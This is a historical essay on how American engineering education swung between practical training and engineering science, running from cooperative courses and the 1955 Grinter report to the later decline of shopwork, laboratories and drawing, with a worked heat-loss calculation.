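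This was weak evidence, because Schneider also needed to know how many of the less successful graduates had held jobs. If most of them had, job experience would not explain the difference. Students who worked their way through college may also have been more determined to begin with. The finding still convinced Schneider, who joined the University of Cincinnati in 1903 and started the first cooperative course there in September 1906. It had 27 students, 12 each in mechanical and electrical engineering and three in chemical.

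The students alternated between a week in class and a week at work. The university later lengthened the periods to two weeks, then a month, then a quarter of a year. Because many students are away at any one time, a college on this plan can enrol more of them without putting up new buildings. It also needs fewer workshops, since employers own the machines. The students earn wages, and they work for customers and against deadlines, as students in Worcester's commercial shop did, but the college doesn't have to run a factory.

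It was hard to make sure that the firms taught students anything. Many employers of the 1870s had used apprentices as cheap labour, and firms could easily do the same with students. Colleges tried to prevent this by making the work part of the degree. Under Clement Freund's 1946 definition, which Akins adapts, the jobs must relate to the student's subject, vary, and grow in responsibility. To graduate, a student must also complete a minimum number of hours to a minimum standard. Nobody had checked on an apprentice's master in this way, although a college could do little to a firm beyond sending its students elsewhere.

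Northeastern University adopted the cooperative plan in 1909, and Pittsburgh, Detroit and Georgia Tech had followed by 1912. Employers, labour unions and the colleges' own teachers all resisted it at times, and recessions and wars interrupted it. In 1929 Schneider told other cooperative colleges that he hoped no two programmes would ever be the same.

Cooperative courses survived but did not come to dominate engineering education. They enrolled about 34,000 students of engineering and engineering technology at 104 schools in 1989, and almost exactly as many at 99 schools in 2004. Between those years federal grants for cooperative programmes ended, and many programmes in other subjects closed. Akins, who admits that he is partly guessing, also blames competition from internships, more generous financial aid and cooperative education's "blue-collar" reputation among professors. Later researchers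 have tried to measure what students gain from cooperative courses.

### Mann's case for teaching both at once

Most engineering students never joined a cooperative course, and the ordinary college course did not teach principles together with practice, as had been promised. When Charles Mann, a professor at the University of Chicago, studied the schools for the engineering societies, the standard plan was still the one they had adopted some fifty years earlier. Students spent two years on mathematics, physics, chemistry and mechanics, and then two years applying them. Departments had since added one specialised subject after another. Mann argued that teaching theory first was wrong, and that engineering education would never be satisfactory until students learned theory and practice at the same time.

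Henry Pritchett, president of the Carnegie Foundation, which paid for the study, compared the idea in his preface to a change in legal training. Law students had once read textbooks alongside a mass of reported judgments, until Christopher Langdell of Harvard had them work out the principles for themselves from a small number of well-chosen cases. An engineering student could study a dynamo, or electric generator, in the same way, analyzing how it worked to arrive at the laws of physics that explained it. Mann also wanted him to run the dynamo and repair it when it broke down, which went well beyond what Langdell asked of law students.

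In a typical college, the same student would learn a lot of physics first and have to pick out the useful parts two years later. The problem was worst in mathematics. Colleges taught algebra, coordinate geometry and calculus as separate subjects, but Mann wanted a single course with practical problems at every step. His criticism also applies to the Russian system, even though it was meant to be practical. Under that system, MIT students learned the operations of a trade before they made anything with them, just as they learned calculus before they had a use for it.

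Mann connected the order in which subjects were taught with the number of students who failed. Sixty per cent of those who entered engineering schools did not graduate. Mann argued that if the early years were mostly abstract mathematics and science, they were a poor guide to who could do engineering, and colleges were sending students away without a fair trial. Shop owners had long said much the same about examinations. Mann proposed bringing real engineering into the first year and developing objective tests of aptitude, though Pritchett admitted that trials so far had not shown the tests to be trustworthy.

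Many engineering teachers believed the reverse. Lanza had told the International Congress of Education in 1893 that every engineering course should first provide good teaching in the fundamental subjects and sacrifice them to nothing else. He thought an engineer who could not derive his own formulae was "a dangerous man to be trusted with responsible work". A student who has learned his physics from a dynamo and a few other machines may not know which principles he has missed, and he may need them for the next machine. Mann could reply that students forget principles they have never used, but neither man had compared students taught in the two ways. Pritchett saw this and wrote that only a thorough experiment could settle the matter. He also warned that starting a new school was sometimes easier than trying an experiment in an old one.

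### Why the Wickenden study changed little

In 1923 the Society for the Promotion of Engineering Education began a much larger investigation under William Wickenden. He had taught at Wisconsin and MIT and was now the assistant vice president in charge of educational work at the telephone company AT&T. About 700 teachers at 150 schools took part, and the society finished publishing the 1,300-page study in 1934. Wickenden then admitted that it had found "no big transforming idea".

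His team had started out believing that about a third of the colleges that gave engineering degrees were below a satisfactory standard. The colleges could not even agree on their basic aims. Like Thurston thirty years before, the team worried that the country offered too little technical training below college level and would fall behind Europe. They considered lengthening the degree to five years, putting a liberal arts course before the engineering one, ranking programmes by merit, and setting a single standard for entry to the profession, but they recommended none of these.

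Downey attributes the result to the mood of the 1920s. Americans had turned against government direction and come to see large companies as the source of rising living standards, so a study that prepared engineers for those companies had no reason to propose anything drastic. The choice of director fits this explanation, since someone who ran AT&T's educational work was unlikely to conclude that colleges served industry too much. But the colleges' independence may be enough to explain the result. Wickenden found them eager to act together "provided their final autonomy is fully safeguarded", and the society had no power to overrule them. Each of the rejected reforms would have forced some colleges to give up students, status or control of their own courses.

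The two results that did follow did not change the curriculum. The society ran summer schools for engineering teachers, which helped the weaker colleges without telling them what to teach. The study also endorsed a new body to accredit engineering programmes, the Engineers' Council for Professional Development. Colleges accepted it because the professional societies had agreed to create it. A single body could now judge courses across the branches of engineering and refuse to approve any it thought inadequate.

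## The case for engineering science: the Grinter report

An American engineer surveyed in the 1920s complained that his countrymen lacked a solid grounding in mechanics, physics and chemistry. He wanted colleges to cut shop courses and "all so-called practical work" as far as possible and spend the time on foundations. Seely quotes a similar complaint from 1893 by Palmer Ricketts, president of Rensselaer, that the colleges were turning out surveyors and mechanics "rather than engineers".

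The critics had a point. Europeans had worked out most of the theory of heat engines and the strength of materials, and the turbine designs for the Niagara Falls power station depended on Swiss and German engineers who were more comfortable with mathematics. Yet most American colleges had hardly changed their teaching. Seely thinks they began to change it in the 1920s because people who could teach the theory had started to arrive from Europe.

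### Teachers from Europe

Stephen Timoshenko, a Russian specialist in the strength of materials, came to the United States in 1922 and joined the Westinghouse electrical company in Pittsburgh. He started an informal seminar there and was amazed by how little theory his students knew. For example, they had never learned to analyse a beam that rests on three supports. An engineer can find the loads on two supports by balancing forces, but with three he also has to work out how the beam bends. Timoshenko ended up teaching them a course that Russian colleges gave to second-year students.

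Timoshenko was just as surprised that most of them had never tested a material to measure how it stretched. At the University of Michigan, which he joined in 1927, he found students who knew nothing about the stresses a metal can safely bear or how it weakens under repeated loads. Robert Thurston had put this kind of testing at the start of his course in 1871, but evidently his example had not spread far. Timoshenko therefore wanted more laboratory work as well as more mathematics, unlike the engineer in the survey.

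From 1929 until the mid-1930s Timoshenko ran a summer school in mechanics at Michigan, where teachers from other colleges learned his methods. He then moved to Stanford, and his textbooks spread the methods more widely.

Theodore von Kármán, a Hungarian, did similar work for aeronautics at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), whose founders wanted engineering to "grow out of physics and chemistry". He introduced Americans to the German engineer Ludwig Prandtl's theory of the boundary layer, the thin layer of air next to a wing in which friction slows the flow. Friction has little effect outside that layer, so an engineer can calculate the outer flow as if the air had no friction and deal with the boundary layer separately.

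Harald Westergaard, a Dane who had studied with Prandtl, came to the University of Illinois in 1914 and stayed to teach the theory of elasticity, which describes how solid bodies deform under load. In the 1920s he used it to explain the behaviour of road slabs for the federal Bureau of Public Roads, and in the 1930s he calculated the stresses in large dams for another federal agency. He treated both structures as solid bodies under load, although building roads and building dams are very different work.

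Before the Second World War, only Caltech had fully adopted this approach, and only the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had tried to remake itself to match. Seely (1999), in *The other re-engineering of engineering education, 1900-1965*, credits the Europeans with laying the groundwork. Two deans, Solomon Cady Hollister of Cornell and Eric Walker of Pennsylvania State University, led the push for change after 1945.

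### What the war did to engineers' confidence

Physicists held many key posts in the wartime laboratories that developed the atomic bomb and radar, and they got most of the credit. After the war, scientists still ran many of the large research projects, and engineers often reported to them even when the work was essentially engineering. Seely describes the engineers' reaction as "physics envy". Frederick Terman was determined that engineers should never again take second place, and he rebuilt Stanford's engineering curriculum around science and mathematics with the help of federal research money.

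Physicists' leadership of wartime projects was weaker evidence of poor engineering education than it seemed. The bomb and radar depended on recent physics, so physicists would probably have led the early work however well the colleges had taught their engineers. But the government was going to pay for more such projects, and engineers who could not follow the physics would have little say in them.

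Several colleges responded with new degrees in engineering science or engineering physics. Illinois had one in the early 1940s, Cornell and Stanford followed, and Pennsylvania State created an honours course in 1953–54. All of them admitted only their brightest students.

In the early 1950s, Gordon Brown and his colleagues in electrical engineering at MIT replaced the ordinary degree's old courses in direct-current machinery and power-plant design with more science, aiming to give engineers nearly the same command of it as scientists had. According to *The Big Ferment in Engineering Education*, in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, power engineers in the American Institute of Electrical Engineers were so attached to the old courses that for a while they seemed likely to refuse to accredit the new programme. They eventually accepted it, but the article raised the question of whether a less powerful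 school could have made the same change. The backing of a national committee would have helped a weaker college considerably.

### How the committee worked

In May 1952 Hollister, then president of the American Society for Engineering Education, appointed a Committee on Evaluation of Engineering Education, chaired by Linton Grinter, dean of the graduate school at the University of Florida. The committee sent a preliminary report to every accredited engineering programme in 1953 and received replies from committees at 122 institutions. It sent a revised interim version to teachers and industry in 1954 and published the final report in June 1955. In a summary for civil engineers, Grinter (1957) wrote that his committee had studied more than two hundred reports from colleges, engineering societies, companies and individuals.

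Robinson and Faulkner (2025) give the most thorough recent defence of the report's conclusions in *Grinter Got it Right*. They argue that the consultation was so extensive that the conclusions are hard to dismiss as the opinions of a few. That is fair, but wide agreement is no substitute for the teaching experiment that Henry Pritchett asked for in 1918.

### The six sciences and the missing time

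The committee named six engineering sciences that every engineer should study, whatever his branch:

- mechanics of solids, including how structures carry loads
- fluid mechanics
- thermodynamics
- transfer and rate processes, meaning how fast heat, matter and momentum move
- electrical theory
- the nature and properties of materials

Colleges did not have to teach these as six separate courses, and the committee encouraged them to try other arrangements. It set a fairly modest minimum in mathematics. Students had to be able to solve physical problems using simple differential equations, which relate a quantity to how fast it is changing. An engineer can use one to calculate, for instance, how long a hot casting takes to cool.

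The committee also suggested roughly how to divide the four years:

| Part of the course | Suggested share |
|---|---|
| Humanities and social studies | about a fifth |
| Mathematics and basic science | about a quarter |
| Engineering sciences | about a quarter |
| Engineering analysis and design | about a quarter |
| Electives | about a tenth |

These shares add up to about 105 per cent, which would be two courses too many in a degree of 40. The committee proposed to find the time by cutting courses that mainly taught vocational skills or current engineering practice.

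That would take much more than two courses away from practical teaching. The table has no line for shopwork, surveying or the operation of machinery, so a college could keep them only by fitting them into design or using electives. The humanities, by contrast, had a secure place at a time when employers were complaining that engineers could not express themselves clearly.

### Whether practice goes out of date

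The committee's main reason for cutting practical courses was that engineering practice keeps changing, so a college that teaches today's methods prepares students for jobs that will soon be different. The committee added that "the teacher's knowledge of practice becomes rapidly outdated", so what he teaches is already partly obsolete.

Electronics shows how strong this argument was in 1955. A student who had spent a term designing amplifiers with vacuum tubes would see transistors replace the tubes in most equipment within about fifteen years, but the rules for currents and voltages in a circuit would stay the same.

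But students can learn something lasting from methods that become obsolete. What John Jervis learned on the Erie Canal served him just as well later, on railways and an aqueduct, and Frederick Taylor valued his months in the pattern shop for something other than patternmaking. If practical work teaches habits of this kind, a college can teach them with out-of-date equipment, and obsolescence is a reason to choose practical exercises carefully rather than to drop them.

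Colleges could also address the committee's point about teachers by keeping them in touch with industry. Before the war, colleges expected their engineering professors to have practised, and many professors spent their summers working for companies or government agencies. If a college stopped expecting this, its teachers' practical knowledge would become even more outdated.

### Whether principles last

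The committee wrote that "some things do not change" and called mathematics, basic science and engineering science a "solid, unshifting foundation" for the rest of the course. The laws of thermodynamics will apply to any new machine, so a graduate who understands them can use them for forty years.

Robinson and Faulkner find another argument in the report and trace it to John Henry Newman, a nineteenth-century English theologian who wrote about the purpose of a university. Newman thought that a student learns little by collecting facts unless he compares them and sees how they fit together. On this view, an engineer studies theory partly to learn how one idea applies to many cases. Jervis had found that his fellow canal engineers lacked this ability.

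Graduates may forget principles even though the principles themselves stay true. Robinson and Faulkner admit that students often fail to retain even the basic ideas of earlier courses, which makes it nearly impossible to build on them without a lot of revision. Faulkner had found that core engineering courses use very little calculus, mostly simple operations such as integrating polynomials. Robinson found that introductory textbooks on electrical circuits published before 1955 made more use of the underlying physics than later ones. Charles Mann had predicted something like this in 1918, when he argued against teaching the sciences years before their applications.

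The committee knew about the problem. It wanted teachers of engineering science to make full use of the mathematics and physics that students already knew, and teachers of design to make full use of both. It called this a "difficult and challenging job, but a very necessary one". Its argument for principles depends on colleges doing that job, because a student who passes an examination in differential equations and never uses them again has gained little that will last, and might have been better off spending the time in the machine shop.

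People can also disagree about which principles matter. John Whinnery, a department chairman when the colleges were applying the report, objected that four of the six sciences dealt mainly with mechanical phenomena and only one with electrical ones. The committee mentioned information theory, the mathematics of sending and storing messages, as a possible addition. Information theory is as permanent as thermodynamics, but it was only a few years old in 1955, and a committee meeting ten years earlier could not have considered it. The list of principles engineers need therefore has to change as new ones are discovered.

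### Whether employers will teach the rest

If colleges cut practical courses, somebody else has to teach practice. The committee asked whether employers would be pleased with the resulting graduates or would prefer "men able to earn their salary immediately upon graduation without special job training", and was confident that industry would accept the arrangement. Industry had the current machines and the people who used them, and no college could afford to keep its workshops as up to date as a factory.

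Westinghouse in the 1920s is a good example of what the committee had in mind. The company had plenty of machinery and skilled workers, but it needed Timoshenko to teach its young engineers how beams bend. If they had arrived knowing that, Westinghouse could have spent the time teaching them about its own products. The example also weakens the committee's argument, because Westinghouse did teach the theory, and published a textbook by Timoshenko through its night school in 1925. An employer that can teach applied elasticity does not need colleges to limit themselves to what cannot be learned at work.

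The larger problem is that employers may not want to pay for training. A graduate engineer can leave for better wages once trained, as apprentices used to. A firm has good reason to teach him its own procedures, which are worth little to a rival, but much less reason to teach general skills such as estimating a job or designing something that is easy to make.

Robinson and Faulkner cite evidence that employers demand more skills from recruits when workers are plentiful, and suggest that the report suited a period of strong growth. They still think employers will train people "if it benefits them". Colleges had no control over whether it did, and a student who started a four-year course in a boom could graduate in a slump.

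The companies that advised the committee may not have been typical either. A large manufacturer can train its recruits itself, whereas a small contractor may need a new engineer to survey a site immediately. If large firms gave most of the advice, the committee would have heard too little from the employers who relied most on practical courses.

### One calculation in several fields

The committee could ask civil, electrical and chemical engineers to study the same six sciences only because the same methods of analysis work in all three fields. Analyzing heat loss through a wall is a simple example.

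Suppose a wall is 0.2 metres thick and its inner face is 20 degrees warmer than its outer face. Its conductivity, which measures how readily it passes heat, is 0.8 watts per metre per degree. Its resistance to heat, for each square metre of wall, is the thickness divided by the conductivity:

0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25

The heat loss is the temperature difference divided by the resistance:

20 ÷ 0.25 = 80 watts per square metre

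An electrical engineer already knows this calculation as Ohm's law, in which current equals voltage divided by resistance. Here the temperature difference takes the place of the voltage, and the flow of heat takes the place of the current. He also knows that resistances in series, where the current must pass through one after another, simply add together. So if the owner adds 0.05 metres of insulation with a conductivity of 0.04, the engineer can work out the new loss without learning anything more about heat. The insulation has a resistance of 0.05 ÷ 0.04 = 1.25, which brings the total to 1.5, and the loss falls to

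20 ÷ 1.5 = about 13 watts per square metre

The insulating layer is a quarter as thick as the wall and cuts the heat loss by five sixths. The same rule also gives the rate at which water seeps through layers of soil, with water pressure in place of temperature. A student who understands the rule can use it in three or four trades, which no course in bricklaying or wiring could offer.

The objection is that he still has to know which numbers to put into the calculation. A thermometer normally measures air temperature, so the 20 degrees may be the difference between the air in the room and the air outdoors. In that case, thin layers of nearly still air on both faces of the wall add a resistance of about 0.17. The bare wall then loses about 48 watts per square metre instead of 80, and the insulated wall about 12. The insulation saves 36 watts per square metre instead of the 67 first calculated,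 so the owner will wait nearly twice as long to get his money back.

The sum is also the same whether the insulation goes on the inside or the outside, because the order of resistances in series doesn't affect the heat flow. But the order does affect the temperature of the masonry. With insulation on the inside, the masonry behind it stays within about four degrees of the outdoor temperature, and in winter moisture from the room can condense there. With insulation on the outside, the masonry stays nearly as warm as the room. A student could calculate this from the same resistances but would have to think to do it, while a builder who has once pulled insulation off a wet wall would know to check.

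The committee was right that one method serves many fields, and this may be the strongest part of its case. But an engineer can't learn from the method alone which questions matter in a particular field, and the committee left most of that teaching to the quarter of the degree it set aside for analysis and design.

### What the committee wanted from design and laboratories

The committee called education in "the creative and practical phases of economic design" the most distinctive feature of an engineering curriculum, though it is often blamed for removing design from engineering courses. It wanted design work in every term of the last two years, and earlier where possible. It thought students learned design from cases and could not learn it by working through a subject in order. Like Pritchett in his preface to Mann's study, it compared this with law teaching. Mann wanted students to do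 real engineering from the first year, while the committee was content to let most of them wait until the third.

The committee was vaguer about design than about science. It named six sciences, and any professor knew roughly what a course in fluid mechanics contained. Robinson and Faulkner quote W. E. Eder, who argued in 1997 that the report came out before anyone had seriously begun to study how designers work. A college that wanted to teach design well in 1955 therefore had much less knowledge to draw on than one that wanted to teach thermodynamics.

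The committee wanted students to learn in the laboratory how to observe something, try to explain it, test a theory against it and devise experiments of their own. It doubted the value of "a set number of stereotyped experiments", in which students follow instructions towards a known result, and preferred a smaller number of problems that students developed themselves with a teacher's help.

This passage seems easier to misuse than Robinson and Faulkner allow when they say that nobody could use it to justify closing laboratories. The committee wrote that colleges should use laboratories "where and only where" they served these aims, and it gave them no fixed share of the degree. A dean who was short of money could have closed a routine laboratory on those grounds and never paid for a better one. Robinson and Faulkner also point out that open-ended experiments are harder to explain and mark.

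The committee said that engineering education needed "experimentation with, rather than standardization of, curricula", and Robinson and Faulkner count at least seven places where it asked for experimentation. Even so, Whinnery recalled that some accrediting teams expected to find a course for each of the six sciences.

### The proposal for two kinds of degree

The preliminary report of 1953 had proposed two kinds of engineering programme, an arrangement that would have met several of the objections to a single scientific course. The committee's professional-general programme would have prepared students for work such as construction, production and running plants. Its professional-scientific programme would have had much more mathematics and science, for students heading towards research and development. Colleges could have kept practical courses for the first group without holding back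 the second, and small employers could have gone on hiring graduates who were useful at once.

The colleges objected, and the committee dropped the idea. The colleges had good reason to worry about status. After a war in which scientists had taken most of the credit, few deans would have wanted to tell their students, professors or state legislature that theirs was the less scientific kind of engineering school.

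Industry did not defend the practical degree either. The industrial representatives who discussed the matter told the committee that they wanted almost all their engineers to come from courses with a scientific emphasis. If they meant it, graduates of the general programme would have been second choice for most jobs. But neither programme existed yet, so the representatives were choosing between descriptions, and an employer who asks for scientifically trained engineers may still complain when a new graduate cannot read a workshop drawing.

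The final report therefore recommended one scientific foundation for every engineering student. Until then, colleges that had tried engineering science degrees had reserved them for their best students, so they had little experience teaching such a course to average ones. Separate degrees in engineering technology later took on much of the practical work, and their aims were closer to those of late-1940s engineering courses than the aims of the new engineering degrees were.

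## Why practical teaching shrank after 1955

Bruce Seely writes in an essay for the National Academy of Engineering that by the late 1960s almost every American engineering school had put engineering science at the core of its teaching. By then, he says, practising engineers were complaining that new graduates could not solve problems and that professors no longer spoke their language.

Engineers still disagree about how much the Grinter committee caused this. Sheryl Sorby, president of the American Society for Engineering Education in 2020–21, and two colleagues blamed the committee's report in *Stuck in 1955, Engineering Education Needs a Revolution*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. They wrote that it "brought about a sea change" and that theory then replaced hands-on work. Robinson and Faulkner reply that colleges took up the science and ignored most of what the committee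 had written about design and laboratories. They quote Irene Peden, who reviewed the report with other engineers in 1994 and thought the committee "did not foresee the selectivity" with which colleges would apply it. Seely also found that colleges changed the reformers' original plans when they carried them out.

Both sides could be right, because a committee can help to cause something it advised against, for instance by naming six sciences precisely and leaving design vague. Robinson and Faulkner compare the committee's words with later complaints, which shows what the committee wanted but not what colleges would have done without the report. Sorby and her colleagues offer even less history, since they mainly argue for opening engineering to a wider range of students. To judge the report's effect, we need to know what else was pushing departments towards theory.

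### Federal research money

Before 1940 a few engineering colleges did research for trade associations, and a few thousand dollars a year paid for a large project. After 1945, according to Seely, quoted by Robinson and Faulkner, federal grants of hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars a year supported whole graduate programmes. Large projects had grown at least twentyfold in real terms, even though prices had roughly doubled by the mid-1950s. The government came to pay for more than 70 per cent of university research.

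Early in the century Anson Marston, a dean at Iowa State, promoted engineering experiment stations, research offices attached to colleges, where towns and states could get unbiased answers to practical questions. A summary of Seely's study of these stations, published on the research grant database Grantome, links the arrival of federal money with a gradual move from teaching tools and machinery towards calculus and physics. Federal patrons such as the military and the Atomic Energy Commission paid for fundamental research, which needed professors and graduate students who were good at mathematics. Departments that wanted these grants had a reason to start preparing such students in their first year. Downey quotes Seely's judgement that by 1968 "the only patron that mattered was government".

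Federal grants explain the decline in practical teaching well at Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), but poorly at small teaching colleges, where the Atomic Energy Commission was never going to pay for a graduate programme. If nearly all colleges changed, something else must have spread the change to those without grants.

### Professors without industrial experience

Hiring may have been one way practical teaching shrank. Suppose that in 1960 a civil engineering department had to replace a professor who had spent ten years with a bridge builder. One candidate had a similar background and no doctorate, and another had just finished a thesis on the vibration of metal plates. Before the war the department would probably have chosen the bridge builder, since colleges expected their professors to have worked in industry. In 1960 a department that hoped for grants would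 choose the plate specialist, who would then teach the design course using what he knew. After three or four such appointments the department might have nobody who could teach bridge building, though it had never decided to drop the subject.

Universities with grants also trained more people with doctorates, some of whom presumably went on to teach at colleges that had none.

Robinson and Faulkner add that research took up professors' time, and that theory is quicker to teach and mark than practical work. Sorby and her colleagues similarly say that professors set homework problems a student could solve with a slide rule because messy ones are hard to grade. As colleges reduced teaching loads, many professors taught only one or two courses and saw little of the rest of the degree. That made it harder to achieve the connection between the sciences and design that the committee had wanted.

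Robinson and Faulkner point out that the committee wanted colleges to choose teachers mainly for their teaching. But it also asked for teaching loads light enough "to allow time for scholarly or creative activities", and thought professors would develop by teaching graduate courses. The committee may not have had anything like the later grant system in mind, but a dean who wanted to build up research could have quoted the committee in support.

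Hiring also helps explain why the change lasted. Seely says that from the 1970s the federal share of research funding fell or at least stopped rising, depending on the field. If grants alone had kept practical teaching out, it should have started to come back then, but accreditors and industry did not bring about major changes until the 1990s. A professor hired at 30 in 1965 would have been 60 in 1995, after three decades of choosing younger colleagues.

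### What the accreditors required

A college with no research at all still needed accreditation. Before the 1950s the Engineers' Council for Professional Development (ECPD) had judged courses mostly by general guidelines. After the report came out, ECPD cited it in setting minimum amounts of study that every engineering programme had to provide:

| Subject | Committee's suggestion | ECPD's minimum |
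|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and basic science | about a year | one year |
| Engineering science | about a year | one year |
| Analysis, design and engineering systems | about a year | half a year |
| Humanities and social studies | about four fifths of a year | half a year to a year |

The accreditors thus kept both science shares in full and halved the share for design. Their minimums took up three to three and a half years, which left each department six months to a year to use as it liked. A department could use that time for more design, a machine laboratory or more theory without risking its accreditation, but even one that preferred practice had to teach at least two years of mathematics and science.

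This is better evidence of selective adoption than most of what Robinson and Faulkner offer. Their main evidence about accreditors is Whinnery's recollection of teams that expected six separate science courses, which would have fitted easily into a year of about ten. That expectation made it harder for colleges to combine the sciences in new ways, but the fixed minimums probably did more to displace practical teaching.

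The Grinter committee did not mean its list for this use, as Robinson and Faulkner point out. But its members had good reason to expect that someone would turn their rough fractions into rules. Solomon Hollister, who appointed them, was also chairman of ECPD's education committee at the time, and in December 1952 ECPD's representatives told the Grinter committee that they were willing to consider numerical standards.

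### The cost of laboratories and the four-year degree

Lyle Feisel and Albert Rosa, in a 2005 article that Robinson and Faulkner quote, say that some colleges cut laboratory courses to save money when enrolments fell and gave the Grinter report as their reason. The saving could be large. A professor can lecture to 90 students for three hours a week, but teaching them in three-hour laboratory classes of 15 takes 18 hours of supervision, and the college must also buy and repair the equipment.

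Some departments may have turned to theory because they had a lot of federal money, and others because they had very little money of any kind. Employers would have seen little difference between them.

Laboratories had always been expensive, as the Stevens Institute found in the 1870s. Falling enrolments explain why colleges wanted to save money, but the report gave them a respectable reason to cut laboratories. Robinson and Faulkner suspect that colleges used the report more to justify decisions than to make them. Even if they are right, the report played some part in the outcome, because a dean who cannot defend a cut to his professors may decide against it.

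The four-year degree also limited how much colleges could teach. After the war Cornell, Ohio State and Minnesota lengthened their engineering courses to five years to fit everything in. Rival colleges said that their students could do the same work in four and start earning a year sooner, and all three soon gave up the longer course. Seely notes that students at almost every engineering college took nearly five years anyway, but the degree was still officially four years long. Each new science course therefore had to replace something, and shopwork and drawing were easy to remove because no accreditor required a minimum of either.

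### Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, a little over two years after the final report. The engineering educator R. K. Miller has written that the launch "turned the tide" in favour of a more mathematical education. Downey argues that Americans had until then measured progress by how cheaply private industry could supply ordinary people with goods. Communism seemed to threaten that way of life, and a satellite passing regularly overhead made the threat feel close. Because Americans saw Sputnik as a triumph of Soviet science rather than engineering, they were willing to let the government pay for more science and scientists.

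By 1959 education took 45 per cent of the National Science Foundation's budget, a sign of how seriously Congress took education, although the figure does not measure how much of the money reached engineering departments. That year a report to President Eisenhower by Lee DuBridge, president of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), recommended building engineering courses around scientific principles common to every branch. According to a chronology from Princeton University, it also called for better preparation in high schools. Caltech had built its engineering courses on common principles since before the war, so DuBridge already favoured the approach before Sputnik, but the launch probably made people in Washington readier to listen.

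Sputnik better explains why doubtful colleges gave in than why the change began. A professor who wanted to keep his surveying course could disregard a committee of deans, but after October 1957 he also had to answer people who thought the country was losing to the Russians.

### Separating the causes

The move away from practical teaching began before both the report and Sputnik. The Wickenden study of the 1920s had already called for less hands-on specialisation and more mathematics and science. Some shop courses had stopped teaching manual skill by the 1930s, and Illinois was offering a degree in engineering science before the surge in post-war grants.

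It is less clear whether colleges without research money changed as much as the others. Seely writes that schools adopted engineering science "almost universally", which suggests that they did. But some engineering colleges still had a practical outlook in the early 1980s, and such a general statement does not show how many shop courses a particular college dropped.

College catalogues could settle much of this, because they list the courses and hours that each degree required. Someone could take perhaps 40 colleges and count the hours of shopwork, drawing, surveying and laboratory classes in every year from 1945 to 1970. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

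| Main cause | Where and when practical hours should fall |
|---|---|
| Federal research money | earliest and furthest in departments with large grants |
| Hiring by doctorate | gradually, as professors with industrial experience retired |
| ECPD's minimums | at colleges of every kind, around the time of their next inspection |
| Cost of laboratories | mostly where enrolments had fallen, with or without research |
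| Sputnik | at many colleges together, between about 1958 and 1960 |

Inspection dates would be especially useful for separating the effect of accreditation from that of Sputnik, because colleges had their periodic reviews in different years but all heard about Sputnik in the same week. If hours of practical teaching fell just before each college's own inspection, the accreditors were probably responsible.

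Neither Robinson and Faulkner nor Sorby and her colleagues cite a count of this kind. They argue about what caused the decline, but neither group has measured its size, and some of it may have happened before 1955.

The most likely explanation on present evidence is that a few leading universities cut practical teaching first, to get research money and because scientists had won the credit for wartime inventions. ECPD's minimums then forced weaker colleges to follow at least part of the way, and new professors made the change hard to reverse. If so, the report mattered mainly because ECPD used it, and Sorby and her colleagues are right that it had a large effect. Robinson and Faulkner are right that its effect was not what the committee had asked for, especially in design. A count of practical hours at each inspection could still overturn this account, most easily by showing that they had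 collapsed before ECPD set its minimums.

### Where the practical courses went

Some practical teaching moved into engineering technology. Universities set up separate programmes in it, then departments and even whole colleges, with courses closer to current industrial methods. A 1971–72 study by the engineering educators' society encouraged the trend. When ECPD changed its name in 1980, it added "technology" to describe its work better.

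Nobody in the dispute over the report says how many hours of practical teaching moved this way. The new degrees seem to have taken in practical courses more than they pushed them out of engineering, since practising engineers were already complaining that graduates were too theoretical several years before the 1971–72 study. But the separate degrees probably made it easier for engineering departments to leave out practical teaching. A dean who received a complaint from a construction firm could suggest that it hire a technology graduate.

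When a practical course such as welding moved to a program open only to technology students, engineering students lost the chance to take it. The country as a whole may have lost much less, since factories and building firms could still hire people with practical training.

The result was close to the two kinds of programme that the Grinter committee had proposed in 1953 and later dropped. An important difference was that students on the practical course now earned degrees in technology, whereas the committee would have given them engineering degrees.

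## The case for restoring design and practice

A typical homework problem in mechanics gives the student a drawing of a beam, with its length, load and supports marked, and asks for the stress in the middle. The student picks the right equation and does the calculation. An engineer at work also has to ask whether the load is realistic, whether a beam is the best way to cross the gap, and what will happen when rain gets into the joint, but whoever set the homework problem has already settled these questions for the student.

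From the 1970s onwards, a growing number of critics saw the neglect of design as the main fault of the engineering science degree. They argued that solving ready-made problems does not teach students to frame a problem, choose among several workable designs, or notice what is likely to fail. In their view, students learn these skills by designing, and the skills take a long time to learn, so the degree has to include design from early on. Most of the critics agreed that engineers needed the sciences too.

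### What drawing taught

The historian of technology Eugene Ferguson (1977), in *The Mind's Eye*, argued that engineers do much of their thinking in pictures. A diesel engine's designer must choose the shape of the combustion chamber, the position of the valves and the length of the piston. Calculation helps with details such as the thickness of a wall, but experience, the space available and a sense of form decide most of the rest. The designer pictures the engine, mentally turns it around and changes it, then draws it so that others can see it.

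Ferguson described how Oliver Evans lay in bed going through the whole operation of his automatic flour mill before he built it. The English canal engineer James Brindley would go to bed for up to three days with a hard problem and get up ready to start work, without having made a plan or a model. When Ferguson was writing, engineering colleges were dropping mechanical drawing, which was less respected than competing subjects because it was less mathematical. A federal programme for recording historic machinery could find students able to draw it only in architecture schools. Ferguson expected the colleges to drop design courses next.

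Ferguson (1994) made the case at greater length in *Engineering and the Mind's Eye*, first published in 1992. In *How Engineers Lose Touch*, a version for the magazine Invention & Technology, he described how students trained until the 1960s. They drew and redrew, which gave them a sense of proportion. They handled materials in testing laboratories, foundries and metalworking shops, and visited power plants and steel mills, where company engineers explained what running the place was like. Once colleges dropped this training, he wrote, students had no reason to be curious about the physical meaning of what they studied. He blamed the loss for a run of expensive engineering failures.

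Drawing can plausibly teach something that calculation does not. A student who draws a pump casing by hand has to decide where every bolt goes, and sooner or later he finds that he has left no room for a spanner. A reader who had studied engineering in the 1960s wrote to *Invention & Technology* in support, recalling classmates with much better marks than his who had no idea which way to turn a nut (*Learning To Engineer*, 1993).

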